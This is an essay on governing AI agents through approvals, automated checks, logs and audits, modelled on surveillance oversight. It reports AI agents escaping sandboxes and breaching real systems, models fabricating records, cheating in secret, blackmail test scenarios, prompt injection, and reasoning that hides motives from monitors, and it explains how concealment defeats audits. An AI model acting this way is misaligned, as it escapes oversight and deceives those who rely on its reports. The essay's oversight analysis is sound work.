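The surveillance model also requires a decision before a system starts operating. A bank-style supervisor may never use its power to delay a system, and the company can take that silence as permission. Advance approval would give the insurer's supervisors written limits to enforce. It is less useful for research inside AI companies, where nobody can list beforehand everything agents will try.

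Above all, the surveillance model protects people outside the company. Supervisors usually promise confidentiality in return for cooperation, and auditors report to the board, so a claimant whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses has no part in either process. The eighth criterion would let the claimant complain. Complaints can also expose a captured supervisor, because they come from people who have no reason to please the company.

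Finance offers customers some remedies, but these do not cover everyone who gives financial advice. Mills found that around 26 per cent of people in Britain trust general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT for such advice, and that few realise the formal routes to redress will not apply. A legislator who copied bank supervision would therefore also have to add a complaints procedure. The finance model works best for carrying out the seventh criterion, but it does not replace the independent approval and review in the third and eighth.

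### Illinois makes audits compulsory

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, objected that American laws made developers publish safety plans but gave nobody the means to verify that they followed them. Illinois has now addressed this with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires audits and which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. California and New York have similar laws but require no audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

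From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. "Large" means that it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that its group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on its safety framework, a public document that must explain how the developer:

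- decides when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and reduces that risk;
- reviews these assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside assessors and takes account of recognised standards;
- protects unreleased models from theft and tampering;
- responds to serious incidents;
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including a model getting around oversight;
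- makes sure that its staff carry all this out, and keeps the framework up to date.

The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain any significant departures from the rules, describe the methods and information used, and disclose conflicts of interest. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow the framework.

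However, the developer writes its own framework, and the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. An auditor could therefore find that a company had faithfully followed a weak plan. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would also compare the plan with the best practice in the industry.

The Act is also too narrow to cover many harms from ordinary agents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This can include a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not a stream of wrongly refused insurance claims. An insurer falls outside the Act if it only uses models.

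Even at the largest developers, the framework only has to cover models above the computing threshold. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. The audits could therefore leave out many of the models that customers' agents run on. Wills's idea of using computing power to decide whom to supervise has the same weakness.

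It is also unclear who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Act calls for a profession that does not exist. The Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and they have until 2028 to prepare.

People harmed by a model cannot sue under the Act. A developer can release a model in Illinois without anyone's approval, as long as it has paid a fee and filed a disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company and its owners.

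## Whether approval in advance can limit what an agent does

Under the surveillance model, an independent body would have to approve the invented insurer's agents before they could start work, and a disclosure statement would not be enough. Approval takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if it restricts what the agents do afterwards.

### One approved category, two uses

A selector, such as the Beirut clerk's email address, leaves little to interpretation. Software searches for the address in the same way every time and changes nothing in the clerk's mailbox. Whoever approves the address knows what the software will do, though not which messages it will find.

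Suppose the approving body allows the insurer's agents to email claimants and clinics about open claims. An agent asks a clinic when a patient went home. It then emails the patient that her claim will probably fail and that withdrawing it could save her trouble, so she withdraws it. Both emails go to approved recipients and concern an open claim. An employee must check every refusal, but nobody checks this case because the agent never refused the claim.

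A permission specifies which tool an agent may use and perhaps the recipient, but it leaves the model to choose how to use the tool. In this case, the harm came from the wording the model chose.

The amount of data a selector returns can also be unpredictable. Under an agreement between Britain and the United States, British authorities can request data directly from American companies. One company may hold only a user's contact list, while another returns years of messages. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a dispute with MI5, the domestic security service, which IPCO thought was giving this difference too little attention. MI5 replied that the judges who review its requests had to assess only the choice of person, not each identifier. IPCO disagreed, and now requires every authority to state the period for which it wants stored data.

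An operator can add similar details to some permissions. The insurer's limits on the amount and recipient of a payment, for example, work much like a selector. The insurer could also restrict its agents to a standard letter with blanks for the name and date, but then it would have little need for an agent. Approving a category limits payments well, but is much less effective for actions whose effect depends on text or code that the model writes.

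Approval in advance limits an agent less when the instruction is vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of agents' mistakes. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent set about deleting branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both requests seemed to call for a deletion, but the agent chose what to delete.

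Individually permitted actions can also add up. An agent allowed to open a claim file might be able to open all of them within an hour, with each opening fitting the approved category. *Authorization Architectures* names limiting such accumulated actions and enforcing permissions while an agent runs as the two main unsolved problems in controlling agents' permissions. A daily maximum on files opened would help here, as it would with split payments.

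### Permissions passed from one agent to another

A selector means the same thing whoever enters it, but an agent that delegates part of a task has to describe that part to the next agent, and the description can leave out a restriction. Suppose an insurer's employee tells an agent to confirm a claimant's travel dates without contacting her employer. If the agent asks a second agent only to confirm the dates, the second agent may well write to the employer.

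A related problem arises in Claude Code when one agent hands a task to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so any task it gets looks fully authorised. Anthropic's software therefore checks the task at handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user asked for, and can block it. The software also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back, because something the agent read along the way may have misdirected it, but this review only attaches a warning.

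*Authorization Architectures* argues that a valid password or access key is not enough to authorize an agent's action. The system must also check whether the action falls within what the person at the start of the chain delegated. Otherwise the agent can become what computer scientists call a "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. A claimant cannot open the insurer's files herself, but an instruction hidden in a document she submits might lead an agent to open them for her. The system therefore also needs to track what prompted each action. Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court does not have this problem, since an intercepted message cannot change the selector that found it.

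An approving body's control over a chain of agents depends on who runs them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents, so the body could inspect the whole chain. In the second, several organisations follow agreed rules, as the insurer and its clinics might, and the body would also have to examine the agreement. In the third, the open internet, agents interact with others under no shared authority. An approval could then bind the insurer's agent but not the agents it deals with, so the body might reasonably refuse to let agents delegate high-consequence actions there.

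### One million applications in Britain

Britain has shown that an independent office can decide individual requests in large numbers. Police forces and other authorities usually need such approval to obtain communications data, which is metadata and not the content of messages. The Office for Communications Data Authorisations began this work in March 2019. IPCO's *OCDA assesses one million applications* (2023) announced in October 2023 that the office had passed that number. It had around 100 staff in Manchester and Birmingham and operated from 7am to 10pm, seven days a week. In March 2024 it merged with IPCO, which publishes the following figures:

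| Year | Decisions | Returned for more work | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 223,322 | 23,596 (10.6%) | 244 |
| 2021 | 242,535 | 20,244 (8.3%) | 282 |
| 2022 | 266,755 | 21,529 (8.1%) | 100 |
| 2023 | 295,904 | 22,688 (7.7%) | 117 |
| 2024 | 320,539 | 29,129 (9.1%) | 65 |

In 2024 the staff sent back one application in 11 and rejected about one in 5,000. They most often sent an application back because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. The next most common reason was proportionality, followed by problems with dates and times. IPCO sees the returns as evidence that its staff examine every application, although the low rejection rate alone could suggest that they approve almost anything. The figures do not show how often applicants came back with a better reason rather than just better wording.

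The staff also have time to read. If 100 people did nothing else for 220 working days of 7.5 hours, they could spend about half an hour on each decision the office made in 2024. The real average is probably lower, since some staff must manage and train the others. At 5 million tool calls a day, the insurer's agents would reach the office's annual total in about an hour and a half.

Even these individual approvals cover groups of items. In 2024, British authorities other than the intelligence agencies obtained about 1.4 million items of communications data, roughly four per authorisation.

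The office also had trouble with urgent requests. Applicants grade the urgency of their own applications, and the office aims to decide those in the most urgent category within six working hours. The share in this category more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25 per cent, and routine applications waited longer. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the most urgent grade. After IPCO raised this with them, the share fell to 18 per cent by November. An operator whose agents must wait for approval before acting would have a similar incentive to call every request urgent.

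Applications for communications data rose by 9 per cent in 2024, and IPCO expected a further rise of 8 to 9 per cent in 2025. Its funding for 2025/26 fell by about 4 per cent, to £15.31 million. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean slower decisions, or fewer and less thorough inspections. A body that approved agents' actions one by one would face this problem on a much larger scale, because running more agents costs an operator far less than hiring more police officers costs a state.

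Britain applies a stricter procedure to far fewer cases. In 2024, judicial commissioners, the senior judges who review warrants, approved all 27 bulk interception warrants they considered. Since that year, an analyst has also needed a commissioner's approval to search bulk intercepted content for confidential journalistic material, and the commissioners gave eight such approvals. An approving body for agents could similarly spend most of its time on whole deployments and a few very sensitive actions.

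### Approving the rules instead of the targets

The United States took approval by category further under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Instead, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a special federal court, reviewed the programme once a year, including the procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collected. The agencies used Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to the public broadcaster Michigan Public (2026).

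The court can examine such rules thoroughly because it does so only once a year. But it does not see the individual targets when it approves the rules, so it depends on later reports and audits to learn whether the agencies chose those targets properly. A body that approved only the insurer's action categories would be in the same position.

Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026, a day after the House of Representatives failed to extend it. Reformers wanted, among other things, to require a warrant for access to Americans' communications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), an earlier law had made the repeal automatic.

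The surveillance continued because the court had already approved it through March 2027, and that approval remains valid without the statute. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for reform, points this out in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). The Brennan Center, a policy institute that also wants reform, had made the same point in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, responding to claims that the surveillance would "go dark".

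The lapse shows that a time limit does not cover everything that can change before an approval runs out. An approval for agents should also list the events that end it early, such as a change in the law.

### People who approve actions all day

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action before the system takes it. The main exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

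The overseers can be the operator's own staff, so Article 14 is closer to supervision than to independent authorisation. The Act does not mention agents as a legal category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that any technical standard based on Article 14 must deal with the gap in oversight when a system takes many steps by itself. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

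The power to stop a system helps only if someone notices that something is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. People who approve one harmless request after another gradually stop reading them, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation", because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

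Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers accept confident, simple summaries, training could favour such summaries, making careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but they do not measure whether it happens.

Human reviewers seem to become less attentive as requests accumulate. In the Anthropic experiment where human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, 1,053 paid testers each received one such command among ordinary requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Still, the difference between early and late requests is hard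 to explain without fatigue or habit.

People seem to look more carefully at larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Part of the difference may reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. But the figures give some support for approving plans, which are more specific than an action category and far fewer than tool calls. The insurer's employee could approve a plan to request two documents and then pay. Software would have to hold the agent to the plan, because a person who approves it may wrongly assume that the agent will follow it.

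When users choose the categories themselves, they also approve very broad ones. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a request for approval. Five per cent of users allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that did so in practice. A category therefore limits an agent only if whoever writes it wants it to be narrow. This is a good reason to let an outside body make the final decision, since it does not have to put up with the interruptions.

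Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Reviewers could record their own opinion before they see the agent's recommendation, take compulsory breaks and regularly do the work without AI. Nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, so an employee whose bonus depends on closing claims should not check refusals. The operator could also plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch. A supervisor would learn much more from this count than from a rejection rate, which can be low because the requests are good or because nobody reads them. But planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

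### Software that checks before the agent acts

Software can pick out the risky actions for people to check. AI safety experts who met in Singapore in 2026 would also relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. The European Court of Human Rights does not relax them for surveillance agencies with good records. An agent that has paid a thousand small claims correctly may still fail on a large or unusual one, so the insurer should trust it only with the kind of action it has tested.

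Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions into three tiers. The agent may always read and search files. It may also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes later. Most other actions, including those that reach outside systems, go to a second AI model called a classifier, which allows or blocks each one before it happens. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation might influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts a person.

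The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The testers caught six that it missed, so adding human approval to the automatic check would have raised the share caught to only about 89.6 per cent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a product that people find more useful when it interrupts them less. An employee who knows the insurer's claims well might do better than a hired tester.

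Results were less favourable in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted in employees' real sessions, and the classifier let through about nine of them (17 per cent). It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Software can therefore make the same mistake as the agent that was told to clean up old branches. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

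A simpler approach uses fixed rules. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. It extracts the text from each call, searches it for 22 patterns typical of known attacks and misuse, and applies the operator's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In their tests, Aegis stopped all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. It typically added about 8 milliseconds to a call, which is little compared with the seconds a model may take to respond.

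Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in the test, but 48 is too few to show that it is close to perfect. A program that misses up to about 6 per cent of attacks could plausibly stop 48 chosen at random. The researchers derived these attacks from documented techniques rather than sampling them at random, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack.

A false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent would also matter to a large operator, because at the insurer's volume it would mean 60,000 wrongly flagged calls a day. All six false alarms in the test came from one kind of database query, so an exception for the tool that makes those queries might remove many of them. But no list of attack patterns would have caught the email that persuaded the patient to withdraw her claim.

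These checks stop an agent when it is about to exceed its permission, which a written approval cannot do by itself. The approving body should therefore ask to see the checking software along with the list of categories. It could require the insurer to test the software on real claims, report how many harmful actions the software missed, and test it again after every change to the model.

### Actions that nobody can undo

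Destroying unlawfully intercepted material prevents its further use, though an analyst may still remember what a message said. Later remedies for an agent's actions are often weaker. The insurer can reopen the patient's withdrawn claim, but this may come too late if she has already cancelled a treatment because she could not pay for it.

For irreversible actions, an operator should not be able to rely on the trade-offs that the Court's global assessment allows. A good complaints procedure can make up for hasty approval of a payment that the insurer can correct later, but it cannot restore a deleted database if no copy exists.

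Many actions are irreversible only because of how the operator has set up its systems. The insurer could hold outgoing payments for a day, keep deleted files for a month, and have agents draft sensitive letters to be sent later. An approving body could demand such delays first and require individual approval only for actions that remain irreversible. This would reduce the number of approvals without giving the agents more freedom to cause permanent harm.

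British authorities need a warrant for "equipment interference", which includes hacking into other people's phones or computers to obtain data. In 2024, the judicial commissioners considered 3,036 such targeted warrants and refused eight. They refused one of 3,059 targeted interception warrants. The commissioners can consider these cases one at a time, but no one could do that for every action the insurer's agents take.

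Under a German bill of August 2026, the Independent Control Council, which approves the BND's strategic surveillance in advance, would also approve active measures, in which the service intervenes in events or systems rather than only collecting information. The council would then have to judge what an operation might damage as well as how far it intrudes on privacy. A body that approves agents' actions would need the expertise to judge both. It is unclear how the BND's new powers would fit with the 2020 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court accepted suspicionless surveillance only by an authority without operational powers.

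### Approved for a simulation, connected to the internet

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

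An independent body reviewing the plans for such a test would probably have approved them, because they described a useful purpose and a closed environment. More detailed action categories would not have helped much either, because the tool calls in a harmless attack on a simulated company may look identical to those in a harmful attack on a real one.

Anthropic blamed the configuration only in part. It also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did. A selector matches the same text in a test as in a live system, whereas these models had to judge which of the two they were in and did so incorrectly.

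Sweden's surveillance system has a useful precaution against the configuration error. The Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate connects the FRA to a bearer only after checking that the access matches the court's permit. Similarly, someone outside the test team could compare an agent's actual connections with the approved list before the agent starts and whenever the setup changes. For a closed test, they could begin by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. If they succeeded, the test would not start.

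## Whether the records can be complete and trusted

Once an agent is running, a supervisor learns what it has done mainly from the agent record. Surveillance inspectors also depend on records, such as the reasons GCHQ's analysts gave for their searches, but they can also interview staff. The same agent may carry out an action, explain it and write the log that contains both. Kainan and Hershman note in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) that nobody remains to answer questions once the agent's session ends.

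### What a record should contain

*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. If a necessary detail is missing, the auditor cannot decide whether the action complied. For one claim that the invented insurer refused, a sufficient record might look like this:

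| The record shows | Entry for the refused claim |
|---|---|
| Who gave the task | The claims manager, at 09:02, with the full wording of the instruction |
| Under which approval | The action category "propose a refusal", valid until 30 June |
| Which system acted | The model, its version and the software that ran it |
| Each tool call and its result | The agent opened the policy and two medical letters, then proposed a refusal |
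| What the agent delegated | A second agent asked the clinic for a date. The entry includes its instruction, its permissions and a link to its own log |
| Who could stop it | An employee who could reject the refusal, the text she saw, and how long she had to decide |

The link to the second agent's log matters because no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning when several agents share a task, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out.

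Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a format for such records. For each run of an agent, a session log lists the prompts, the reasoning text, and the tool calls with their results, in order and with times. When the work is finished, software outside the agent's reach signs a statement that names the outcome, the accountable person and the logs. An auditor could start from a refused claim and find every agent that worked on it. If a supplier announced that a model was faulty, the auditor could also find every claim the model was used on.

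The format was designed mainly for programming. A log only has to identify the session and the software that ran the agent, and list at least one event. The model's name, the session that started this one, and the human reviewers are all optional, and no field records who could have stopped the agent. In customer-service cases, an operator may omit the session log if it contains a supplier's secrets. A regulator would have to make these details compulsory for high-consequence actions such as refusals. Kainan and Hershman describe the components of their system but do not report results from using it.

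### A complete log that cannot settle the question

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two agents in the same organisation. One can read a "deal room", which holds confidential information that could move share prices, and the other can message a trading desk. The organisation permits both actions but must keep the confidential information from the traders.

The log might show the first agent opening a file at 10:00 and the second sending a message at 10:20. Even if the log lists every action and nobody has altered it, an investigator cannot tell from it whether the message contained anything from the file, and the legal question depends entirely on that.

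Janssen argues that the record needs two additions, which logging more actions in the same way would not supply. The first is labels that connect events to legal categories, so that the investigator can see that the file held protected information the desk was not allowed to have. The second is information about how the events relate, in this case whether the message drew on the file.

The same problem arises when an investigator asks whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether an agent's delegated authority was still valid when the agent used it, or whether a person could have intervened. A log may show that a payment went out at 09:43, but not whether anyone with the authority to stop it had enough time to do so. The insurer would need a similar link between events if a claimant suspected that a medical letter from an old claim had influenced a new refusal.

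However, labels can be wrong, and some connections are hard to record, since information may pass through the model's internal calculations or through an employee who reads one screen and types into another. Janssen plans to test his argument by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a plain log, a log with links, or a log with links and labels. If the first panel answers questions about connections as well as the third, his argument is wrong. He has not yet reported results.

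### Hash chaining

Hash chaining makes later changes to a log visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, while even a small change produces a completely different one. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's code from its text and the code of the entry before. The codes in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer:

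| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 Agent opens claim 417 | none | 7c3a |
| 2 | 09:15 Agent proposes refusal | 7c3a | b91e |
| 3 | 09:43 Employee approves refusal | b91e | 04d2 |

1. At 09:43, the software sends the last code, 04d2, to an outside auditor.
2. Someone later changes "refusal" to "payment" in the second entry.
3. The auditor recalculates the codes. The second entry now produces 55f0 instead of b91e, so the third no longer produces 04d2.
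4. The auditor knows that someone has changed the log since 09:43.

The auditor needs to receive the code promptly and keep it where the operator cannot change it, because the chain gives no protection until an outsider holds a code.

The chain also cannot prove that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent wrote that a clinic had not replied when it had, the chain would preserve the false entry. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that checks invoices. The auditor is certain to notice if an operator later alters the agent's list of suspicious invoices, but may not notice if an instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent overlook an invoice, because the log is still intact.

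Digital signatures have the same limits. Kainan and Hershman explain that a valid signature shows who produced a record, but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact. A signature also does not prevent anyone from deleting the record, so they propose that software block the work whenever the record is missing.

Omitted actions are the hardest to find. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) observes that the agent normally writes its own log and that nothing else records each action. If the log contains an action with no matching approval, an auditor can conclude that the agent broke the rules, provided that the list of approvals is complete and the agent does not log actions it never took. But a log without violations does not show that the agent followed the rules. To show that, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a second record that the audited party does not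 write.

The insurer has several such records, including its bank's list of payments and its mail server's list of emails. If the bank shows 1,204 payments and the agents' logs show 1,203, a supervisor knows that one is missing from the logs without having to trust the agents. No outside record shows which files an agent read before it refused a claim, so the insurer's file system would have to log each time an agent opens a file.

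### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make logs compulsory for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep logs.

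*AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that one company can be both provider and deployer. An insurer that built its own agents on another company's model could be both, and the model's developer would have separate duties.

None of these articles applies yet. According to Kainan and Hershman, an amending regulation, 2026/1744, makes them apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

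The insurer's agents may not count as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies customer-service agents as high-risk if they form part of insurance decisions. But Annex III refers to risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so a travel insurer could argue that its claims agents fall outside it.

Six months may also be too short. A claimant refused by the insurer in January might not find a lawyer until September, when the log could be gone. Keeping the log longer would require limits on who may see the personal data in it.

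The larger gap is in what the records must contain. The European Court of Human Rights expects enough detail for a supervisor to assess necessity and proportionality, whereas Article 12 does not expressly require labels or links between events. Janssen thinks a plain log might satisfy part of Article 12 and still provide no evidence that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible. European standards bodies are writing a standard on logging and oversight, prEN 18229-1, which could fill in some of the details but was still a confidential draft in early 2026.

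### Why more audits can leave violations better hidden

No supervisor can examine every record, so the prospect of an audit also has to discourage violations. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model an agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. An agent that takes the unauthorised action also chooses how thoroughly to hide it. The developer sets the chance of an audit and the sanction, a penalty in the agent's training objective.

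Their condition for deterrence can be written like this:

q ≥ (largest value of (g − k) ÷ d) ÷ S

Here q is the chance of an audit and S is the sanction. The agent's gain from the violation is g, hiding it costs the agent k, and d is the chance that an audit finds the violation despite the hiding. Both k and d depend on how thoroughly the agent hides, so the developer has to calculate the fraction for each level of hiding and use the largest. With invented numbers, and a gain of 10:

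| Hiding | Cost (k) | Chance that an audit finds it (d) | (10 − k) ÷ d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| Some | 2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Thorough | 6 | 0.1 | 40 |

The largest value is 40, so the developer would have to audit at least 40 per cent of actions if the sanction were 100, but could audit 1 per cent if it were 4,000. A developer can write a penalty of any size into an agent's objective, whereas human employees cannot pay unlimited fines and may refuse to work under the threat of them.

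Now suppose that 1,000 agents would each gain 10 points from a violation, another 1,000 would gain only 3, and the sanction is 100. If auditors check 3 per cent of actions, all 2,000 agents do best by violating the rules openly, and the auditors catch 2.7 per cent of them, or 54. If the auditors check 5 per cent, the agents with little to gain stop. The others continue, but they now do best by hiding their violations to some extent, which leaves them with an expected 6 points instead of the 5.5 they would get by violating openly. The auditors catch only 2 per cent of them, or 20.

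Violations have halved, so the extra audits have helped. But the number caught has fallen by almost two-thirds, and a supervisor who relied on that figure would overestimate the improvement. If auditors checked 15 per cent, the remaining agents would hide thoroughly and the auditors would catch 15. Gans and Holden also find that the harm an undeterred agent causes to other people can rise as audits increase.

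Evidence must therefore survive. If thorough hiding still reduced the agent's gain by 6 but left no evidence, d would be zero and the agent could keep the remaining 4 without any risk. No audit rate or sanction would then be high enough to deter it. The developer would have to reduce the gain, make hiding harder, or secure the evidence. This is a strong reason to follow Kainan and Hershman's advice to keep the logs and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools.

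Rare audits also deter an agent only if it cannot learn beforehand which actions the auditors will check. A supervisor of the insurer could choose which actions to audit after the agents have acted.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the incident that METR investigated. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which could only lose them the credit for the task. Stopping also earned them nothing, so an unauthorised attempt was never worse than giving up. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden blame the size of the sanction and a grader that was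 fixed in advance, rather than the records.

Giving agents credit for stopping would change this calculation. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) supports this idea with a second model. In its simulations, after a developer introduces a penalty, agents learn to work honestly on tasks they can solve and to cheat secretly on those they cannot. If agents earn enough credit for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, they learn to report it instead of cheating.

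Before giving an agent real work, an operator can test whether it reports a missing record or fabricates one. *Give your agent a job it cannot finish* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which someone removes one receipt from a set of expenses and tells the agent to match every expense to a receipt. The agent passes if it names the missing receipt and leaves the records unchanged. Neely notes that OpenAI's audits have found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The insurer could run the same test by removing a medical certificate from an old claim, then repeat it with many different files.

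The Gans-Holden model is theoretical, and Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, rightly warns against reading its results as measured failure rates. The basic idea of deterrence has some experimental support. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* placed three leading models in a scenario in which earlier models had resorted to blackmail, and told them how likely an audit was. As the stated probability rose from zero to 95 per cent, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points. But the experiment tested the effect of a statement in the models' instructions, not a penalty in training, and Gans and Holden caution that a penalty on paper may not change which action an agent prefers. The insurer also does not train the model its agents use, so if a regulator fines the insurer, only the developer can build that fine into the agents' objective.

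### Whether written reasoning shows why a model acted

An agent's reasoning text may not describe what led to its action, and its reports may conceal failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite separate research in which each of these happened.

Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier models reached only about six minutes, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The insurer's employees may need less than 40 minutes to decide a simple travel claim. Mathematics is a different kind of task, but an agent might well be able to decide such a claim without writing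 down the real reason.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), the researchers behind it, add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. They found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing. They also found that training by trial and error, or on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through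 their reasoning.

The agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping. An agent has to write down some steps to solve certain complex tasks, and it sometimes writes openly that it is about to break a rule. Such a passage is good evidence of a violation, though its absence is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. It often is the main clue to an unfair refusal, because the letter looks the same whether the agent refused the claim for a good reason or a bad one.

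A supervisor can test an agent's explanation in a way that would be hard with a human analyst. If the agent says it refused a claim because a document arrived late, the supervisor can change the date in a copy of the file and run the agent again. If it still refuses, lateness was probably not the deciding reason. Since an agent may not behave the same way twice, the supervisor would need to run each version several times.

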